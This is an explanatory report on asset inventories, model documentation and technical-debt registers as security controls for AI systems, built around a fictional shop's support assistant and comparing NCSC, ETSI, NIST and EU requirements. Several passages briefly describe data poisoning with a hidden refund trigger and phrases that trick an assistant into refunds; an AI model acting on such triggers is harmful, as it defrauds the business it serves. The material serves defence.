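# Asset inventories, model documentation and technical debt as security controls for AI systems

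## What the three controls are and why they count as security

Asset inventories, model documentation and the management of technical debt are three practices that security agencies recommend to organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An asset inventory is a maintained list of what a system depends on, with the location, owner and dependencies of each item. Model documentation records what a model is, the data that went into it, the instructions it runs under and its limits. Technical debt consists of engineering shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Managing it means recording the shortcuts, monitoring them and fixing them. The three practices appear together in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with partner agencies abroad in 2023.

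Security people call all three "controls". One definition of *security control* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers management and operational safeguards as well as technical ones. A lock on the server room is a security control, and so is a rule about who may approve a change to the software. Both help protect a system's confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) or availability (it works when people need it).

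### An example system

The remaining terms are easier to explain with a fictional example. An online shop that sells household appliances runs a customer-support assistant on its website. The assistant uses a language model that another company trained and released as "open-weight", meaning anyone may download its weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that, together with its architecture, determine what it does. The shop's data team then fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on a dataset (an organised collection of examples) of old support conversations.

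When a customer asks a question, the software searches a database of manuals and return policies, then passes the best excerpts to the model along with the question. It also passes a system prompt, which contains instructions the shop wrote in advance. These tell the model to be polite, discuss only the shop's products and refer any refund above 100 euros to a person. Questions that the shop's own model handles badly go to a larger model at an outside company through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The assistant can also call three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and open a ticket for a human agent.

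Each of these parts is an AI asset, meaning anything an AI system depends on that has value or that someone could attack. Less visible assets include the secret key for the outside API, the logs of customer conversations and the open-source libraries the system is built on. NCSC's *Asset management*, general guidance from 2021, distinguishes between assets that must be configured correctly for a system to be secure and assets that an incident would harm. The fine-tuned weights fall into both groups. A dependency is an asset that another asset needs in order to work. The assistant depends on the refund tool, which depends on a payment library, so a flaw in the library also affects the assistant.

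NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session on a draft AI security profile, outlines a minimum list of what organisations might record about an AI product. The list includes entries for nearly every part of the shop's assistant, including the fine-tuning data, the system prompt, the documents the software searches and the outside API. It has no separate entry for the tools an assistant can call, although the refund tool is the only part of this system that can move money.

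### How AI systems differ from ordinary software

If the shop's old refund page had paid out too much, a programmer could have found the line of code that sets the limit and corrected it. A language model's weights contain no such line. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), describes the behaviour and vulnerabilities of AI as more opaque and harder to predict than those of other computer systems. It adds that the flaws are harder to verify, diagnose and document, and that some are hard to fix because they are inherent to the model or its training data.

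Because behaviour comes from data, an attacker can change what the system does without touching the code. One way is data poisoning, which means planting malicious examples in the training data. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, lists it among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. In the shop's case, someone might slip conversations into the fine-tuning set in which an odd phrase always leads to a refund. The model would learn that pattern, and a reviewer who read every line of the code would see nothing wrong.

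Teams routinely retrain models and extend datasets, and NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warns that this makes a hostile change hard to tell from a legitimate update. Accidental damage can also go unnoticed, because a file corrupted in storage or transit can make the model worse without causing any error when the system runs.

The shop's assistant also depends on suppliers: the company that trained the open-weight model, whoever collected that company's data, the developers of the libraries and the operator of the outside API. Most of them don't know the shop exists. NCSC and its partners observe that organisations that build on other people's components usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks in them.

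All this makes provenance more important, meaning the record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it. In ordinary software, a provenance record supplements inspection. For a model, it often has to replace inspection, though it is weaker evidence because a dataset with an impeccable history can still contain poison. But a team can check that history against a warning, which it cannot do with a model's parameters. Megas and colleagues seem to make a similar distinction in their proposed priorities for securing AI systems. They give data inventories a priority of 1, noting that modified data could be a sign of poisoning, and hardware inventories a priority of 3, noting that standard practice applies.

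### What goes wrong without each record

Suppose that months before launch, a developer at the shop set up a test copy of the assistant on a spare server, with a working key for the refund tool, and then moved to another project. Nobody listed the copy. In spring, the maintainers of a library that both copies use announce a serious flaw and publish a fix. The operations team updates the live assistant the same day, but the test copy keeps running the flawed version. When the shop tightens the rules on who may log in to its AI systems, nobody applies them to the copy, and when it shuts down old systems, it leaves the copy running. To patch, restrict or retire all its systems, the shop first needs a list of them.

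NCSC-NZ's *Critical Controls*, from New Zealand's cyber security agency, says that an up-to-date record of assets helps to ensure that patches reach all of them and that no unknown systems remain on the network. NCSC's asset guidance adds that when an organisation loses track of an asset, it also loses track of any gaps in that asset's protection.

Documentation is useful when a warning concerns what went into a model. Suppose researchers report tampering in a public collection of help-desk conversations, and the shop's data team had mixed some public conversations with its own. The model's weights contain no readable record of its training data. If the team wrote nothing down, it cannot tell whether it used that collection, and it must either retrain the model on data it trusts or keep the assistant running without knowing whether its training data was tampered with.

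Poisoned data tends to be discovered after training, if at all, so the ETSI standard requires developers who use public data to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of a web page, and the date and time of collection. The date matters because if an attacker altered a page in March, only those who copied it afterwards are at risk. With both the source and the date on record, a team can check reports of poisoning against its own data, though this catches only poisoning that somebody else has found and described.

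Once the shop finds the bad data, it also needs to know which of its models used the tainted conversations and which earlier version it can return to. One dataset may feed several models and one model may draw on several datasets, so NCSC advises developers to treat datasets and models as separate entities, each with its own record. The shop also needs to log changes to its prompts. If someone deletes the 100-euro limit from the system prompt, the assistant may start approving large refunds even though the code and weights haven't changed, and the log is the quickest way to see why.

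Technical debt is a weakness that somebody knew about from the start. The developer who built the refund tool needed access to the payment system. Permission for refunds only would have taken two days to arrange, and the launch was on Monday, so the developer took full access, which could be set up in five minutes. The developer left a comment in the code, "restrict this later", and changed jobs some months afterwards. The shop now has an assistant that talks to strangers all day and holds a tool with far more power than it needs. Accepting that risk for a week may have been sensible, but the shop then lost track of it. An entry in a register, with an owner and a date, would have kept the decision visible after the developer left.

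NCSC and its partners do not consider technical debt bad in itself, but they expect a lot of it in AI because development moves fast and the field lacks well-established protocols and interfaces. Plenty of it does not affect security. For example, an untidy script that only one analyst runs can probably be fixed later. ETSI does not use the term "technical debt", but it asks for something close to a debt entry when an operator adopts a poorly documented or poorly secured model. The operator must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place.

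### The paperwork objection

A sceptical engineer will object that none of this is security, because an inventory doesn't stop an intruder, and staff could have spent the hours they put into filling in records on narrowing the refund tool's permissions.

Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, makes the same complaint. This memorandum from the director of the White House budget office to federal agencies withdrew an earlier policy on the software supply chain because it had put "compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still ask suppliers for a list of the components in their software, and they must continue to maintain a complete inventory of software and hardware. The memorandum offers no data to support its criticism and does not deal with AI, so it settles little about how much documentation is worth having. Still, it kept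 the inventory requirement while cutting other security paperwork, which suggests that inventories are useful for more than compliance.

Some controls block attacks, such as a login or a cap on what the refund tool can pay out. The engineer is right that the inventory, the documentation and the debt register do not, but detection, repair and recovery depend on them. Deleting them would not give attackers a new way in. However, when a warning came, the shop's staff would have to work out under pressure what they own and what is inside it.

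NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which Megas and colleagues adapt to AI, reflects this division. It groups security work under Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, with asset management under Identify. NCSC explains some of the dependencies: monitoring requires knowing which systems produce useful data, and a recovery plan requires knowing which systems the business cannot do without. The guidance adds that asset management can help avert many incidents, but it supports this by explaining how asset management helps, without giving a figure.

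The two kinds of control can work together. NCSC suggests that an organisation issue digital certificates, which machines use to prove their identity to one another, only to assets on its register. An unregistered machine then cannot authenticate to other systems. The certificate check blocks the machine, but the organisation needs the register to know which machines should have certificates.

The objection is partly right. NCSC concedes that too much bureaucracy drives staff to work around the process and use unregistered tools, so a longer form can produce a less accurate inventory. The records are also useful to an attacker. NCSC explains in its machine-learning principles that someone who learns which public model a system descends from can develop attacks on that model and then use them against the system. The shop's inventory names the public model, so the shop has to guard its records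 like any other sensitive asset. The records also have to be used. NCSC says that asset management "is not about making lists or databases that never get used", and even a complete record protects nothing if no one consults it.

The same guidance suggests a practical test of whether a list is in use: can the organisation quickly answer "does vulnerability X affect us?" when news of a serious flaw breaks? For the shop's assistant, the flaw might be in a library, the open-weight model, a set of conversations or the company behind the outside API. If the shop is affected, its records also need to show where every copy of the component is, including the one on the spare server, and who has the authority to switch off the refund tool on a Saturday night. The British Government Security Group's *Documenting service assets* lists knowing who is responsible for each asset as one of the main benefits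 of writing assets down.

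## What official guidance, standards and law require

The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and its partners cover all three controls but are voluntary. ETSI has since turned their advice on inventories and documentation into a formal standard, and European Union (EU) lawmakers have made some documentation compulsory. Neither ETSI nor EU lawmakers have done the same for technical debt.

### The 2023 guidelines

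NCSC published the guidelines in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 16 other countries. They cover an AI system from design to operation, and all three controls appear in the section on development. Much of the text is statements that a well-run provider should be able to make about itself, such as "You know where your assets reside". These are easy to turn into a checklist, but the guidelines do not specify what evidence would show that a statement is true.

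The guidelines count user feedback as an asset, along with assessments of a model's unsafe capabilities and likely failures. If the shop's testers wrote a report on which phrases trick the assistant into approving refunds, that report would also be an asset, since a thief could use those phrases to get refunds. A provider should be able to track its assets, confirm they are authentic and keep successive versions. After a compromise, it should be able to restore a known good state (a stored version it trusts).

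Documentation should cover the creation, operation and life cycle of models, datasets and system prompts. The guidelines list the security-relevant contents:

- the sources of training data, including fine-tuning data and human feedback
- the intended scope and limitations
- the guardrails, which are rules that restrict what the system may do
- the retention time and how often to review the system
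- potential failure modes
- cryptographic hashes or signatures

NCSC and its partners advise developers to compute and share cryptographic hashes as soon as a model is trained. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file changes. Developers need to compute it early because a hash computed after someone has tampered with the file would match the altered version. The agencies suggest recording this information in model cards, which describe a model's training, intended use and limits, in similar cards for datasets, and in software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are machine-readable lists of software components.

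The guidelines advise identifying, tracking and managing technical debt from the earliest stages of development. They state that fast development and missing protocols are likely to lead to high levels of debt in AI, but do not explain how. Both could affect the shop. When a better model comes out, the team may patch the old system prompt to suit it because a rewrite would take too long. If there is no common convention for how a model calls a refund tool, the developer has to write the connecting code by hand, and the next model may break it.

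The guidelines also recommend that, when planning to retire a system, providers consider the risks it could pass on to similar future systems. At the shop, that would mean checking that nobody copies the refund tool, with its excessive access, into the next assistant. The guidelines list what documentation should contain and suggest a format for it, but they do neither for a debt record.

### The European standard

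ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or a law requires them to.

A provision worded with "shall" is a requirement that an organisation has to meet if it claims to conform, while one worded with "should" is a recommendation. Most of the provisions on records apply to one or more of three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. One organisation can hold several roles. The shop holds all three because it fine-tuned the model, runs the assistant and controls the old support conversations.

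| Provision | Applies to | Wording | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-1 | All three roles | Shall | A comprehensive inventory of assets, including how they connect and depend on one another |
| 5.2.1-2 | All three roles | Shall | Processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure assets |
| 5.2.1-3 | System operators | Shall | Disaster recovery plans that cover attacks specific to AI |
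| 5.2.1-3.1 | System operators | Should | The ability to restore a known good state |
| 5.2.3-2 | System operators | Shall | A written justification for using a poorly documented or poorly secured component |
| 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Shall | An audit trail of the system's design and of plans for maintaining it |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Developers | Should | Data sources, scope, limitations, guardrails, retention time, review frequency and failure modes |
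| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | Shall | Hashes for model components that they make available to others |
| 5.2.4-2 | Developers | Shall | How they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Developers | Should | The source of each item of training data, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection |
| 5.2.4-3 | Developers | Should | A log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works |

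Under the inventory requirement, the shop would have to list its assets and also record the links between them, such as the one between the refund tool and the payment library.

The standard requires a recovery plan but only recommends the ability to restore a trusted version. Provision 5.2.2-5 also requires developers and operators to test their recovery plan, which should expose a missing backup. An operator could still meet the standard by planning to rebuild the system from scratch, however long that took. The shop would do better to treat restoration as a requirement.

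The documentation provisions have a similar gap. Developers must keep an audit trail, but the provisions only recommend most of the contents that would help in an incident. A developer could conform without describing any known failure modes, so anyone assessing the records has to read them rather than rely on a claim of conformity.

The log of prompt changes is also only a recommendation under 5.2.4-3, but 5.1.2-3 requires developers to keep an audit trail covering the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts. A developer with no record of prompt changes would struggle to meet that requirement.

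Operators who adopt a poorly documented model must also share their written justification with end-users in an accessible way. The standard counts consumers as end-users, so the shop would have to give its customers this justification. Under 5.2.3-3, developers and operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the shop could not rely only on the test results that came with the open-weight model.

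The ETSI standard grew out of the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the government published in January 2025 as voluntary guidance and as the intended basis for such a standard. ETSI's definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code". The Code has closely matching principles on assets and documentation. Like the standard, it has no principle on technical debt.

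### Where the standard leaves technical debt

ETSI cites the 2023 guidelines for its principles on assets, supply chains and documentation. None of its 13 principles deals with technical debt, but several provisions cover parts of the problem. One is the rule on poorly documented components. Another is that developers must have contingency plans for systems they cannot update (5.4.1-1.1). When developers or operators retire a system, they must also involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details (5.5.1-2). This would apply to the shop's forgotten test copy, but only if someone remembered that it existed.

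Provision 5.1.2-6 also applies to the refund tool. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and to assess the risk of those permissions. The developer who took full access to the payment system on the first day broke this rule.

These provisions set conditions that a system has to meet, but they do not cover shortcuts that somebody took knowingly and meant to reverse. The standard does not require an organisation to list the shortcuts in its own code, give each one an owner and a date, or review the list. An assessor could therefore object to the refund tool's permissions but not to the lack of a debt register.

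The ETSI standard also omits the guidelines' advice on future systems, so an organisation that works to it has to add debt management on its own initiative. The standard's disposal rule could even work against that advice, because the configuration details a team deletes may be the best evidence of what it got wrong. A team that wants to learn from an old system should write down the system's known shortcuts before deleting anything.

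### The draft American profile

NIST's profile for AI is still unfinished. Megas and colleagues published the preliminary draft in December 2025 as the Cyber AI Profile. The project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence". NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, according to Collins (2025) in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*, but in November 2026 the project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

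The draft Cyber AI Profile may still change. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent AI terms among the main themes of a January 2026 workshop. Any checklist based on the draft should note which version was used.

For each security outcome, the draft gives advice in separate columns for securing AI systems and for using AI in cyber defence. Its most useful list for an inventory is in the defence column, where Megas and colleagues name models, APIs, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. In the column on securing AI systems, they say only that standard practices apply, and warn that AI embedded in purchased products can be hard to identify. A reader who checked only that column would miss the defence list, which suits the shop's assistant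 well because "integrations and permissions" would cover the refund tool and its access to the payment system.

For documentation, the draft suggests extending an SBOM to cover AI components. The result is usually called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), and the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have proposed minimum elements for it. The draft also recommends version control for hardware, software, settings and training data, because it is hard to predict how a change will affect an AI system. Data records should include any transformations that the training software applies in memory. If the shop's software strips names from conversations as it loads them, the stored files differ from the data the model was trained on.

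The draft's entries on assets and supply chains do not mention technical debt. The closest match in the underlying framework is an outcome that organisations assess, record and track changes and exceptions. An exception is an approved departure from a rule, and the shop could have recorded the refund tool's temporary access as one.

The profile will be voluntary, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that it could become a benchmark that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs use to judge whether an organisation took reasonable care. This is a forecast about an early draft, but it gives American companies a reason to keep records they can compare with the profile.

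### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and it applies to providers outside the EU if they put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its heaviest documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about appliances is not a listed use, but using the same model to rank job applicants would be.

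The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are now fixed, whether or not technical standards have been published, and advises companies not to plan on another extension.

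The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities the information to assess it. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the provenance of training data, the use of third-party pre-trained components and changes made over the system's life. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The Digital Omnibus amendment extends this option to "small mid-caps", which Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of at most 150 million euros or a balance sheet of at most 129 million.

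An incident team that receives a warning about poisoned data could answer many of its questions from this documentation. But the documentation is meant to let an authority assess a system, and the team also needs to know where every copy is running. A provider could meet the documentation duty and still have a copy running on a forgotten test server.

The amended Act also covers documentation that one company needs from another. Suppose a recruitment firm bought the shop's assistant and turned it into a tool for screening applicants. The firm would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the shop would have to supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The shop could avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The European Union has added breaches of this duty to the offences that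 can lead to fines.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that relies on this exemption needs dated records showing when the first unit went on sale and what has changed since. The rule may discourage providers from reducing technical debt, because a redesign that removes an old weakness could bring the whole system under the Act.

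Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many assistants, have separate duties. Since 2 August 2025, they have had to maintain technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. According to Legal 500, the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Act exempts providers of many free and open-source models from the technical documentation duty, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The shop may therefore receive less documentation for its open-weight model than for the one it uses through an API.

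Only "harmonised" standards create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, and the ETSI standard is not one of them. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports only one harmonised standard so far, on quality management. The bodies drafting the others missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will require manufacturers of products with digital elements, which can include AI systems, to produce an SBOM from 11 December 2027. The SBOM must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components a product uses directly. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the law does not prescribe a particular format. If an appliance maker built a similar assistant into an oven, the SBOM would have to name the payment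 library but not the smaller libraries that library relies on, although a flaw in one of those could be just as dangerous.

SafeDep's *SBOM and the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* quotes the Act's definition of an SBOM, which refers to components in a product's "software elements" and doesn't mention models or datasets. A manufacturer could list every library in the oven and leave out the conversations that shaped the assistant's behaviour, so an ordinary SBOM is likely to miss the parts that set AI apart from other software.

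Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, of actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to SC Magazine UK's *EU Cyber Resilience Act to impose new software security obligations*. Twenty-four hours is very little time to work out which products contain a faulty component, so manufacturers have a reason to prepare component lists well before December 2027.

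The Act also limits some technical debt, though it does not use the term. Products must not have known exploitable vulnerabilities. Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains these as weaknesses that an attacker could use under practical conditions. Once the requirement applies, a manufacturer cannot record such a weakness as debt and ship the product anyway. A debt register might serve as evidence that the manufacturer knew about a vulnerability, which could tempt staff to leave the worst items out.

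The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act both apply to high-risk AI systems that are also products with digital elements. The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment that such a system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer still has to produce the technical documentation that the AI Act requires.

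Most of these duties probably do not apply to the shop, because its assistant is not high-risk and the shop runs it on its own website without selling it as a product. Such an organisation would adopt the three controls mostly by choice or because a contract requires them.

| Source | Legal force | Asset inventory | Documentation | Technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines, NCSC and partners | Voluntary guidance | Know where assets are, track them and be able to restore them | Models, datasets and system prompts, with sources, limits and hashes | Identify, track and manage throughout the life cycle |
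| EN 304 223, ETSI | Voluntary standard with binding terms for those who claim conformity | Required, including interdependencies | Audit trail, hashes and origin of public data required; most other contents recommended | No principle; partial cover through rules on components, permissions, updates and disposal |
| UK Code of Practice | Voluntary | Closely matches ETSI | Closely matches ETSI | No principle |
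| NIST profile, Megas and colleagues | Voluntary, preliminary draft | Models, APIs, keys, agents, data, integrations and permissions | AIBOM and version control | Not named under assets or supply chains; exceptions recorded and tracked |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Law from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | No separate duty | Technical documentation with the contents in Annex IV | Not named |
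| AI Act, general-purpose models | Law since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 | No separate duty | Technical documentation, with an exemption for many open-source models, and a public summary of training content | Not named |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law, with reporting since 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027 | SBOM covering at least top-level dependencies | Technical documentation for the product | Not named, but no known exploitable vulnerabilities allowed |

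## Building an inventory of AI assets

An organisation should decide what its inventory covers, and what counts as one entry, before it starts looking for assets. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) follows that order. CISA and its partner agencies wrote it for industrial control systems, such as those that run power stations and waterworks, but most of its steps apply equally to a chatbot. The appliance shop's steps would be to set the scope, choose the unit of record, find the assets, give each one an owner, map dependencies and permissions, rank the assets, decide what triggers an update, and remove what is no longer in use.

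### Scope and the unit of record

CISA advises deciding who requires the inventory, who collects and checks the data, and what counts as an asset. The shop could limit the list to its support assistant, but that would leave out the chatbot that a pricing analyst has connected to the sales database. If it tried to list every use of AI, staff would soon disagree about whether to include the spam filter. A workable compromise is to keep full records for systems that the shop builds or that can move money or read personal data. Every other system gets a short record of what it is, who uses it and what data it receives.

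The unit of record is whatever gets its own entry. A good rule is to give a separate entry to anything the shop may need to replace, switch off or trace on its own. This includes the weights, the dataset, the system prompt, the API key and each of the three tools. Two running copies of the assistant get two entries, because switching off one leaves the other running. A single entry for the whole assistant would leave no way to look up which other systems use the same dataset, and an entry for every file would produce a list of thousands of lines that nobody would maintain. The software libraries can go in a component list for each system, which the inventory links to.

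An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and other software carries it out. Agents need a finer unit of inventory because two people can run the same agent with very different powers, depending on what their accounts can access. Microsoft's security software for company laptops therefore counts an agent as "a combination of a user, a device, and an agent type" (Canale and Soulis, *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026), and the shop could do the same in its inventory.

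### The fields that AI adds

Most IT departments already have some inventory of hardware and software. CISA's high-priority fields include the network address, manufacturer, operating system, physical location and user accounts. There is also a field called "model", but it means the model of a device. An inventory of AI assets needs further fields:

| Asset | Fields to add |
|---|---|
| Model | Version, the model it descends from, the datasets used to train it, every place where a copy runs |
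| Dataset | Source, collection date, terms of use and consent, models trained on it |
| Prompt | Link to the current text, version, who approved the last change |
| Agent | User, machine, underlying model, actions it can take without approval |
| API key | Where the key is stored, what it unlocks, when it expires |
| Tool connection | What the tool can do, which account it acts through, any limits |
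| Data flow | What data leaves, where it goes, which outside company receives it |

The record should list where a key is stored but never contain the key. Canale and Soulis follow this rule in their program for detecting agents, which records that a key is present without copying its value.

Data flows are easy to forget because no one can point to them. In their draft profile, Megas and colleagues recommend mapping the paths of training data and of requests to a model. The shop's map would show that difficult customer questions go to the outside API, possibly with names and addresses. They also suggest separating internal network traffic generated by people from that of AI tools and other automated processes. Traffic to the sites that supply models and datasets deserves particular attention because it can reveal an attempt to tamper with the supply chain.

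### One central list or links between registers

The shop already has several partial inventories. The cloud provider's console lists servers, a secrets store holds the keys, the code repository contains the prompts, and the finance department has the contracts. The data team probably keeps its own spreadsheet. The shop can copy all this into one list, or leave the details where they are and link to them from it.

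CISA recommends a central database, which gives an incident team one place to search. However, details copied into it can go out of date. When the operations team moves the model to a new server, the cloud console shows the change immediately, but the database is wrong until somebody updates it. Linking to the source systems instead of copying from them avoids this problem, but a search then has to go through five systems, some of which may be down during an attack. The search also fails if the data team calls the model "helpbot-3" and the operations team calls it "support-prod".

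Most organisations should probably keep a short central index that lists each asset's identifier, type, owner, rank and main dependencies, with links to the registers that people update in their daily work. Each asset has to have the same identifier in every register. The organisation should also keep a recent copy of the index where an attacker on its network cannot reach it. A company with one AI system and a dozen assets can use a spreadsheet instead.

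### Finding the assets

The quickest way to start an inventory is to diagram a system with the people who built it. The diagram will cover only the assets they remember, so the organization then has to search for the rest. Some of these will be shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without the knowledge of the people responsible for security.

| Method | What it can turn up | What it misses |
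|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Connections from the company network to known AI services | Laptops used elsewhere, models that run on a laptop, services missing from the catalogue |
| Sign-on records | Services that staff enter with a company account | Personal accounts |
| Expense records | Subscriptions and usage bills | Free tools, AI features in products the company already pays for |
| Code scans | Keys, model names and tool connections in company repositories | Scripts that nobody uploaded |
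| Cloud scans | Servers, storage and AI services in known cloud accounts | Accounts nobody reported, machines in the office |
| Software lists from laptops | Installed AI products | Scripts with no installer, whether anyone uses the product |
| Staff declarations | What people use and why | Whatever people forget, hide or do not recognise as AI |

Network logs only help if someone knows which addresses belong to AI services. Microsoft sells a tool that matches traffic against a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications, but Canale and Soulis point out that it cannot discover applications missing from the catalogue. Logs also do not identify the program behind a connection, so the shop's approved assistant and an analyst's private script look the same if both call the same AI company.

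Expense records miss free AI tools, which leave no invoice. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* describes a survey of 2,000 people in the UK and US that the security vendor BlackFog commissioned in November 2025. Among respondents who used unapproved AI tools, 58% relied on free versions. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, adds that personal accounts and AI features inside ordinary business software also make AI use harder to see. A vendor can switch on such a feature in an update, without a new purchase or login.

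Staff declarations can cover some of these gaps, but only if people feel safe making them. An employee who expects to lose a useful tool has a reason not to declare it. Canale and Soulis warn that blocking tools without first seeing who uses them pushes people towards less visible channels. The shop would probably get more declarations if it promised not to punish anyone who declares a tool by a certain date and offered an approved alternative.

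None of these methods would reliably find the assistant's forgotten test copy. It runs on a spare server in the office, so a cloud scan would not cover it, and nobody pays a subscription for it. The shop has a better chance of finding it by checking the payment system's list of accepted keys. If the test copy has its own key, the list will contain one that matches no record. If it shares a key with the live assistant, requests using that key will come from two addresses instead of one.

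### What surveys show about shadow AI

The broadest survey evidence comes from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers, and 58% of employees said they intentionally used AI at work. Canale and Soulis quote the survey's findings that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Employees can break a policy without using an unlisted tool, for example by pasting confidential data into an approved chatbot. The 61% is more worrying for building an inventory, because it suggests that asking staff will miss a lot of AI use.

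Most of the newer figures come from companies with something to sell. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) covers a survey by the software vendor PagerDuty in which two-thirds of office professionals said they had used AI tools they knew their employer did not permit. *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers one by another vendor, TrustedTech, in which 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of other employees. Neither article gives a sample size. In the BlackFog survey, 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without approval.

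These surveys used different questions and samples, so their percentages cannot be combined into one estimate. They all show that the practice is common, and both BlackFog and TrustedTech found that senior staff are more relaxed about it than junior staff. An inventory team that asks each manager to declare the tools in their department may therefore be asking its heaviest undeclared users. TrustedTech also found that about 14% of employees did not know whether the AI tools they used were approved, so those employees would not think to declare them.

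The 2025 edition of IBM's yearly study of organisations that have suffered a data breach covered 600 organisations, and one in five reported a breach due to shadow AI. Only 34% of the organisations with AI policies regularly checked for unapproved AI, according to IBM (2025). In the 2026 edition, shadow AI played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. The Ponemon Institute conducted 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations for that edition, and Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* notes that IBM sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour. Because the study includes only organisations that had suffered a breach, it cannot show that shadow AI makes a breach more likely. Some of the increase may also have come from investigators starting to look for shadow AI.

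### Agents that no inventory lists

The security vendor Snyk examined nearly 10,000 developers' machines, which is better evidence than asking people what they use. Canale and Soulis report that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server installed, a program that offers tools to AI agents through the widely used Model Context Protocol. Snyk found that some of these servers were missing from the companies' central inventories. It also estimates that security teams see about a third of the AI their organisation uses, but this figure comes from customers of its own discovery product, who may have bought it because they suspected a gap.

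Canale and Soulis tested how well software can find agents on a Windows laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, mostly short scripts that kept calling an AI service and running harmless commands, and nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads were "behavioural twins", the same scripts connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. They ran everything five times on one workstation.

A detector that compared program names with a catalogue of AI tools found none of the 12 agents, because a homemade script runs under the name of a general-purpose program such as Python. Two other detectors looked only for suspicious behaviour, defined as a program holding an internet connection and running commands. They found nine and ten of the agents, but also flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector, the paper's own program, checks both behaviour and the identity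 of the service that the program connects to. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads.

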